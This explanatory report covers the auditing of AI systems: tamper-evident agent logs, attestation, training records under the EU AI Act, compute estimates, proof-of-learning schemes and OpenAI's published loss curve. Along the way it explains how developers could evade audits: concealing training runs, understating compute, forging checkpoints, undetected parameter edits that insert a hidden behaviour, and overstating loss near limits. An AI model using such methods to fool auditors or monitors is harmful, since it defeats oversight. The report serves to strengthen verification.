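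In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the snapshot, but refused to punish it by declaring Autopilot defective without a trial. Auditors will often be in a similar position, since they can seldom tell from a missing record whether somebody lost it or hid it.

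The recovered data didn't settle who was to blame either. In the video that greentheonly made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said radar data showed the car detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned the driver.

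On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% to blame (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)*, 2025). Tesla owed $243 million, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the missing data. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal, and Tesla appealed. Three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed briefs supporting Tesla. The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

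The company under examination held the main record, ran the search, and decided when the search was finished. The plaintiffs could check its answer only because they found someone who could read a second copy that the police had kept. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

A court in another Florida case did find that Tesla had acted wilfully. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the October 2025 order, which concerned test reports that Tesla had failed to hand over. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of reports and related material four days before the sanctions hearing, 22 months after the first of the two orders it had disregarded. Electrek attributes this finding to Bloom, the judge in the Benavides case, who made no such finding.

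### Linking entries with hashes

Cryptography can make a log hard to change without detection and stop a company from later denying that a record existed, but it can't make the company search its servers properly.

The basic method is the hash chain. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so every hash depends on everything earlier in the log. The table shows three entries for a payment like the one to Harlow Paint. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters when made with the common SHA-256 method.

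| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to pay £1,840 | none | a3f1 |
| 2 | Manager 3 approves | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Bank accepts the payment | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose someone changes £1,840 to £840 in the first entry. Its hash becomes 5d08, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, a3f1, so a program that recomputes the hashes will detect the mismatch. The forger can put 5d08 into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's hash and breaks the link to entry 3. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the change. The chain will then be consistent, but with a different final hash, such as 1b6e. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the new final hash with a copy of the original, e95b, that the forger couldn't reach.

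Checking one entry in a very long chain is also slow, because the auditor must check every link between that entry and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, called the root, represents the whole log.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of eight entries, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Each additional hash doubles the size of the log that the proof can cover, so twenty 32-byte hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, which may contain other customers' data.

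### Signatures and replaced keys

A digital signature links a record to whoever holds a particular secret key. The signer uses the secret key to compute the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the record changes afterwards, the check fails.

The public copy of Bloom's order shows how little this can prove. It carries an electronic attestation from the US Government Publishing Office, dated 19 December 2025, that nobody has altered the document since the office released it. Bloom signed the order on 14 April, and the attestation doesn't cover the eight months in between or show whether her findings were right.

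Signatures on a log also fail if an intruder steals the key, because the intruder can then rewrite old entries and sign them again. Bellare and Yee addressed this in 1997 with a property they called forward integrity. The software uses each key for a short period, computes the next key from it by a method that nobody can practically reverse, and then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds that day's key but can't work out Tuesday's, so they can't change Tuesday's entries without being detected. They can still forge entries from Wednesday onwards.

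This protects an honest operator from intruders, but a dishonest operator could keep copies of the old keys and use them to deceive an auditor. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of agent logs on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains, and signatures. The company being audited could still forge a log at the highest level if it holds the signing key and no outsider has an earlier copy of the log.

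### Depositing hashes with an outsider

The remedy is to give the latest root to someone outside the company at regular intervals. Crosby and Wallach designed logs for this purpose in 2009, using trees that let an operator prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Public certificate logs apply the idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A website's owner can search these logs for certificates issued for the site without permission.

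An outside deposit also prevents a company from showing one version of a log to the auditor and another to a court. Both versions can have an intact chain and valid signatures, but only one can match the deposited root.

If Tesla's servers had deposited a hash of every snapshot on arrival, the plaintiffs could have shown in 2023 that the company had received theirs. They would still have needed the snapshot, because nobody can reconstruct the data from a hash.

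*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a working log for AI agents that combines these methods. The log chains its entries, groups them into batches, computes a Merkle root for each batch, links each batch to the previous one, and records the result on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions and measured how often each set of protections revealed the tampering.

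| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With outside deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one in ten edits and one in ten deletions because the last entry has no later entry to check it against. It caught the others easily because the simulated forger evidently didn't recompute the later hashes. A company falsifying its own log would recompute them, so the table's last row best shows what an auditor needs. In that row, neither the chain nor the batches helped without the deposit.

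The protections add little time or storage. A plain log entry took a median of 20 microseconds to write and occupied 272 bytes, while a fully protected one took 48 microseconds and occupied 512 bytes. Closing a batch, which happened once every 100 entries, took about 30 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds a language model may need to respond.

The cost of the deposits depends mostly on the blockchain. From measurements on a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that depositing a root for every 100 entries would cost $6,885 per 100,000 entries on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An agent that writes one entry per second would produce 100,000 entries in about 28 hours. Up to 100 seconds of its most recent entries would have no deposit, so an intruder could rewrite them without detection. Depositing a root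 for every ten entries would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

Most audits probably don't need a blockchain. The researchers consider one justified mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on an outsider they both trust. A regulator or audit firm that received one root by email every hour could detect the same changes, if it kept the emails and noticed when one was missing. The researchers didn't test their system against simpler arrangements like this.

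The design also eases the conflict between permanent logs and data protection. The chain contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and the name of the tool, while the full content sits in separate encrypted storage. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. It can also make personal data unreadable by destroying the keys, without breaking the chain. It is uncertain whether this counts as deletion under EU law. The operator could also destroy the keys to embarrassing entries, so an auditor should treat an entry that nobody can open as missing evidence.

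*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale et al., 2026) proposes audit trails that cover training and governance decisions as well as deployment.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these methods proves that a log is complete, and entries can disappear even when everyone is honest. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that writes every decision about an AI agent's actions to a shared log. When two processes wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the records were lost without an error message. With eight processes, 31.32% were lost. Some of the surviving lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them, which went unnoticed unless someone counted the damaged lines separately.

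Losses on this scale would leave many investigations with incomplete traces. The trace of the payment to Harlow Paint had seven entries. If each entry had a 9.66% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, only about half of such traces would survive complete. At 31.32%, only 7% would. A hash chain computed from the surviving entries would pass every check despite the missing entries. Agent Flight Recorder avoids these losses by sending all entries through a single writer, which orders them before adding them to the chain.

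Numbering events also helps, if the software assigns each number when the event begins and not when it writes the entry. An auditor who finds entries 1, 2 and 4 then knows that entry 3 is missing. For a similar reason, Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of an agent's work. Without these markers, an auditor who finds no approval in a log can't tell whether nobody approved the action or the software failed to record the approval. But numbering won't help an auditor find an action that bypassed the logging software, because that action never received a number.

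Records held by other parties can reveal what is missing from an operator's log. An agent's operator can leave a payment out of its own log but can't remove it from the bank's records. Like a financial auditor looking for unrecorded sales, the auditor should start from the bank's list and look for each payment in the operator's log. The same approach might have helped Tesla, which had sent the car a confirmation for a snapshot that its staff later couldn't find in the index. Routinely comparing confirmations with index entries could have flagged the missing entry in 2019, years before anyone asked for the snapshot.

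### False entries and the wrong model

An entry can also be wrong from the moment the software writes it. The flight recorder on the Lion Air aircraft stored a faulty sensor's readings, and a hash chain would have protected those false values as well as true ones. Investigators could compare the faulty readings with those from the second sensor. Similarly, an auditor can compare an AI agent's log with an independent record of the same event, such as the recipient's copy of an email recorded as sent.

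The name of the model in a log entry needs checking too. "Version 3.1" is only text that the operator's software inserts, and it will stay the same if someone replaces the model and forgets to change the label. Some processors can provide better evidence through remote attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, including the model's parameters if the engineers have set it up that way.
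2. It signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer built into it.
3. The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
4. The auditor compares the hash with that of the version in the technical file or test report.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation to show that logs are complete as well. If every request from an agent to a tool has to pass through one program, and the hardware attests that this program is the published version with logging intact, the operator will find it much harder to leave actions out of the log. They haven't built this yet, and they warn that somebody could steal an attestation key or that an agent could act through a channel outside the protected program.

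Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and it proves only what ran on the attested machine. A company could direct the auditor to an attested server and send its customers to a different one. The auditor can reduce this risk by using the service as a customer or by requiring an attestation with every answer customers receive.

An auditor can test the whole logging arrangement with unannounced checks. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests at random times, records what happened, and later asks the operator for the matching log entries. If the log omits 5% of events at random, 60 requests give about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If it omits 1%, the auditor needs about 300 requests for the same chance. The auditor can also compare the logged content with the answers received, which would expose false entries. The operator must not be able to recognise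 the requests, because it could then log them correctly and continue to omit other events.

Such a sample will usually miss rare failures. Tesla told the court it had never before encountered the circumstances in which it lost track of the Key Largo snapshot. If that is true, an auditor who had asked for a few dozen other snapshots would probably have received them all. For crashes and other serious events, it is safer to check every record soon afterward, while the other copies still exist.

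## Records of how a model was trained

A developer might say that it trained a model without patients' records, or with less computing power than a legal threshold. An auditor needs records of the training run to check either claim. Logs from the running system can't show what went into the model, and training may have ended months before the first customer used it.

Training a language model repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the software gives the model a batch of text, and the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The software then measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small model in 18,000 steps of about 490,000 tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A run like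 this can leave six kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | The training program, the model's design, the size of each adjustment, the random seeds | Whether the documentation describes the method the engineers used |
| Data order | Which text the model read at each step | Whether particular material went in, and when |
| Loss curve | The loss at each step | Where training went wrong or restarted |
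| Checkpoints | The parameters at regular intervals | How the model behaved earlier, and where to start a repeat |
| Hardware records | The chips, their hours, speed and failures | How much computation the run could have involved |
| Engineers' notes | Faults, decisions and reasons | Why somebody changed the plan |

Developers keep much of this for their own benefit, because a run that crashes has to restart from a checkpoint. They seldom publish it.

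### From Meta's logbook to a fully open model

Developers usually keep training logs private, but in 2022 Meta published its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The run used 992 chips and lasted about two months, including interruptions. The accompanying paper reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and more than 100 machines taken out of service. Several times the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) rose sharply, and the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with a lower learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters). They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but switched back when progress stalled.

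An auditor could learn from Meta's training notes that no single list of settings produced the model. A model card that gave only one planned learning rate would have described the run inaccurately. The notes also include engineers' reasons for changing the settings, which a loss curve can't show, but some of those reasons are guesses made during a crisis. Because Meta didn't release the assembled training data, an outsider couldn't repeat a part of the run that went badly to find out whether the text or a faulty chip had caused the problem.

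The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, went much further with Olmo 3 in November 2025, publishing the training data, code and logs, along with checkpoints from each stage of training. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and was first trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, then in shorter stages on harder material, long documents and following instructions. An auditor can search the data for benchmark questions that the model may have memorised. If the finished model treats women's CVs worse than men's, the auditor can run the same test on earlier checkpoints to find the stage at which the difference appeared.

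Even with all this, an auditor has only the institute's word that it published all the training data. To test that, someone would have to repeat part of the training.

### What the EU can ask for

Few developers of the largest models publish anything comparable, but Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation and supply it on request to the EU's AI Office or national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning serious risk on a European scale.

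Annex XI requires the provider to document the model's design and number of parameters, the training method, and the main choices and assumptions. The provider must also explain where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for bias. Finally, it must report the computing resources, the training time and the known or estimated energy use.

The Code of Practice turns this list into a Model Documentation Form, which signatories keep for ten years. The form separates the answers meant for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies that build products on the model. Signatories enter the amount of computation, the time in chip-days and the method of measurement, so an official can compare these entries.

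Even a completed form contains only totals and descriptions. Neither the form nor Annex XI requires a provider to keep checkpoints or a record of the order of the data, so an official could learn that a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens but be unable to repeat any training step.

The Commission can request any additional information it needs to assess compliance under Article 91, which could include loss curves and hardware records if they still exist. If that information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

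Article 92 doesn't mention training data or checkpoints, so a provider could argue that access to "the model" means access only to the finished one. Nobody has yet tested that argument in court. The Commission would be safer requesting the training records early, under Article 91.

### Checking the amount of computation

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, such as additions and multiplications. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. A provider slightly above the threshold therefore has a reason to underreport the number of operations.

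An auditor can estimate the figure from the model and its data, or from the hardware. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept both methods. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. For an invented model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

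Suppose the provider also reports that 5,000 chips ran for 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks. That makes 5 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and the provider says it achieved 35% of this on average:

5 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 35% = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The match is good evidence only if the figures come from independent sources, and a provider could easily invent the 35% efficiency figure. At 56% efficiency, the same chips would have performed just over 10²⁵ operations in the same time, enough to train on 24 trillion tokens. A provider could therefore conceal 9 trillion tokens by understating both the amount of data and the chips' efficiency. The auditor can check the efficiency figure by running the training code on the same chips for a few minutes and measuring its speed.

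Figures reported honestly may not match exactly. OPT-175B processed about 300 billion tokens, which implies 3.2 × 10²³ operations. According to Meta, the run amounted to roughly 33 days of continuous training on 992 chips, at up to 147 trillion operations a second each. That gives 4.2 × 10²³ operations, about a third more. The gap could have innocent causes, since 147 trillion was the highest speed, not the average, engineers often have chips repeat some calculations to save memory, and every restart repeats work. But the extra 10²³ operations would also have been enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, so an auditor who accepts a gap of that size can't rule out an undisclosed smaller run.

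The size of the dataset can also mislead an auditor. OPT's dataset contained about 180 billion tokens, and some of them were used more than once in training. An auditor who put 180 billion into the formula would get 1.9 × 10²³, well under half the hardware figure.

Neither sum detects training that the provider leaves out altogether. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model followed the main run with reinforcement learning that took another 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But if the provider omitted that stage from both the token count and the chip-hours, the two sums would still agree on 6.3 × 10²⁴. An omitted second run on another cluster would also go undetected, even if it trained a larger model that wrote some of the 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines count later stages and the generation of such synthetic data towards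 the total, so leaving them out would break the rules even though the two sums would still agree.

To find omitted training, the auditor has to start from everything the chips did. The 5,000 chips can run for a total of 43.8 million chip-hours a year, and the reported run used 11% of that. Cloud invoices, electricity meters and the cluster's job list can show how busy the chips were for the rest of the year. Most of that time will have gone to failed experiments, other models and paying customers, so separating out any omitted training would take work. A provider that rented chips through another company might still avoid detection.

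### Repeating parts of the training

An auditor would learn much more by repeating a whole run, but for the invented model that would take another 5 million chip-hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating a small part of it.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a model's owner to prove that it trained the model rather than stole it. During training, the owner saves checkpoints, the settings, a list of the data used at each step, and hashes of that data. The verifier first checks that the starting parameters look random or come with a proof of their own. It then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps in between on the listed data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

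The weights a verifier gets by repeating part of the training never exactly match the recorded ones, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the verifier has to allow some difference. To save money, the verifier repeats only the parts that changed the weights most in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected these to include any forged parts. They argued that a thief would need at least as much computation to forge a proof as the owner had needed to train the model.

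Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. One method places invented checkpoints so close together that each change is smaller than the permitted difference, and alters the training data so that repeating a step hardly moves the parameters. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that a verifier could defeat this method by requiring more frequent checkpoints and permitting a smaller difference. They then built forgeries that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed. The rule of checking the largest changes is a weakness because a forger who knows it can control which changes the verifier repeats. The researchers, who included several members of the original team, concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training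 works.

An AI audit poses a harder problem than theft because the developer did train the model, has all the computing power it needs, and may want to lie about the data. Choi and colleagues designed "proof-of-training-data" for this case. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, and has to fix the order of the data in advance. It computes a hash from all the data and a number it chooses, and the hash determines both the starting parameters and the order in which the model reads the data. Changing one character of one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't finish training, remove embarrassing documents from the list, and claim that the rest produced the same checkpoints.

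The verifier also checks whether the model was recently trained on the data. Choi and colleagues found that a model is unusually good at predicting text from the latest stretch of training, and that this effect fades as training continues. If a checkpoint is not unusually good at predicting the text that supposedly came just before it, the checkpoint is probably false. Using 1% of the data, these checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training, which would be about 65,000 chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model.

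The researchers tried to fool their own method, mostly with a version of GPT-2 that has 124 million parameters.

| Forgery | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide data used in the second | Detected: the parameters jump, and the model shows no trace of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | Detected: the invented checkpoints show no memory of the data |
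| Subtraction | Claims data that it didn't use | Flagged, even when only 5% of a stretch was missing |
| Addition | Trains on extra data that it doesn't disclose | Detected by repeating the affected stretch, but missed if the amount is modest and confined to a few stretches |
| Small edits | Changes the parameters slightly, for example to insert a hidden behaviour | Not detected |

A regulator would probably worry most about undisclosed data, which the memory test can't detect because the verifier doesn't have the text. Repeating randomly chosen stretches of training works if the developer spread the extra data widely. If a run has 18 stretches and nine are affected, a verifier who repeats three has about a 90% chance of hitting at least one affected stretch. If the developer altered only one, the chance falls to 17%. Repeating three stretches also means redoing a sixth of the whole run.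 More frequent checkpoints reduce the compute needed for each repeat without lowering the chance of detection, as long as the same share of stretches is affected.

The developer of a real model would also have to trust the verifier with its data and parameters, and the verifier would need chips similar to those used in training. Choi and colleagues could test the method on larger models only because EleutherAI, a research group, had published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models. The largest model they tested had a billion parameters.

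The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training material during that stage and nobody can fix the order of that material beforehand. Developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap matters more now than it did in 2023.

A hidden run leaves no transcript to check, and Shavit, one of Choi's co-authors, addressed that problem in a separate 2023 proposal. Advanced chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the parameters they were working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every fingerprint to a declared run and supply its transcript. Governments would also track who buys the chips, so that a developer couldn't train on chips the inspectors didn't know about. If a company used 5% of its chips for a secret run, and those chips kept the evidence, a sample of 60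 would probably include at least one of them. The scheme needs chipmakers and governments to cooperate, and it still relies on a sound method for checking transcripts.

Some later work has made repeated training runs more exact. Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, makes different kinds of chip carry out calculations in the same order, so that they produce identical results. If two parties repeat a run and get different results, a referee finds the first step at which they differ and recomputes only that part. The verifier therefore no longer has to allow for differences that a forger could exploit. But the developer has to use this software from the start of training, and it slows the chips down. Exact results also don't reveal undeclared runs.

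### OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published one training record for 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and for one unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on the measure OpenAI published, and to cross each limit only once they can monitor their models well enough.

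The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the unreleased model at about 0.76. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI tested all three models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it says it kept out of training.

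METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

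The ratio is sensitive to small errors because the early decline was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), each token would be harder to predict, and the loss per token would rise by about 0.05 even if the model were equally good. Correcting for that would add roughly 0.015 a year to the early decline and cut the ratio from seven to about four. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the loss per character.

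The post on Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the post's author doubts it. Outsiders can't check whether the later models' training data included code resembling the sample, which would lower their loss on the sample.

Even if every point on the curve is right, the curve doesn't show what caused the decline. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, part of the steep decline is catching up and may not last. gw relies on public remarks by OpenAI's president and on guesses about which models share the same pretraining. OpenAI's chart has only dates on the horizontal axis.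 Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation there instead, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs.

According to Techkoll, two indices that combine many capability tests, including METR's own, show no matching acceleration. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long written answers, a skill that improves test scores but doesn't affect the loss.

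On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Techkoll reports Kaplan as saying that reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss the same stage that Choi's method can't verify. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their values aren't directly comparable.

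Limits would also change the incentive to report honestly. A company that wants to impress investors would like its loss to look low, but a company approaching a limit would have a reason to overstate it. It could do this by reporting the loss of a slightly earlier checkpoint or by measuring loss on text that is harder to predict.

Outsiders with more access may not be able to publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the testers saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

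A loss figure is much easier to verify than a training run. An auditor could run the model on text that the developer has never seen. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of text, that takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over one chip-hour at 35% efficiency. Repeating the test on the older checkpoints with the same text would show whether the decline became steeper in 2026. OpenAI would need to have kept those checkpoints, and the auditor would need hashes recorded at each release to confirm that they were the right ones.
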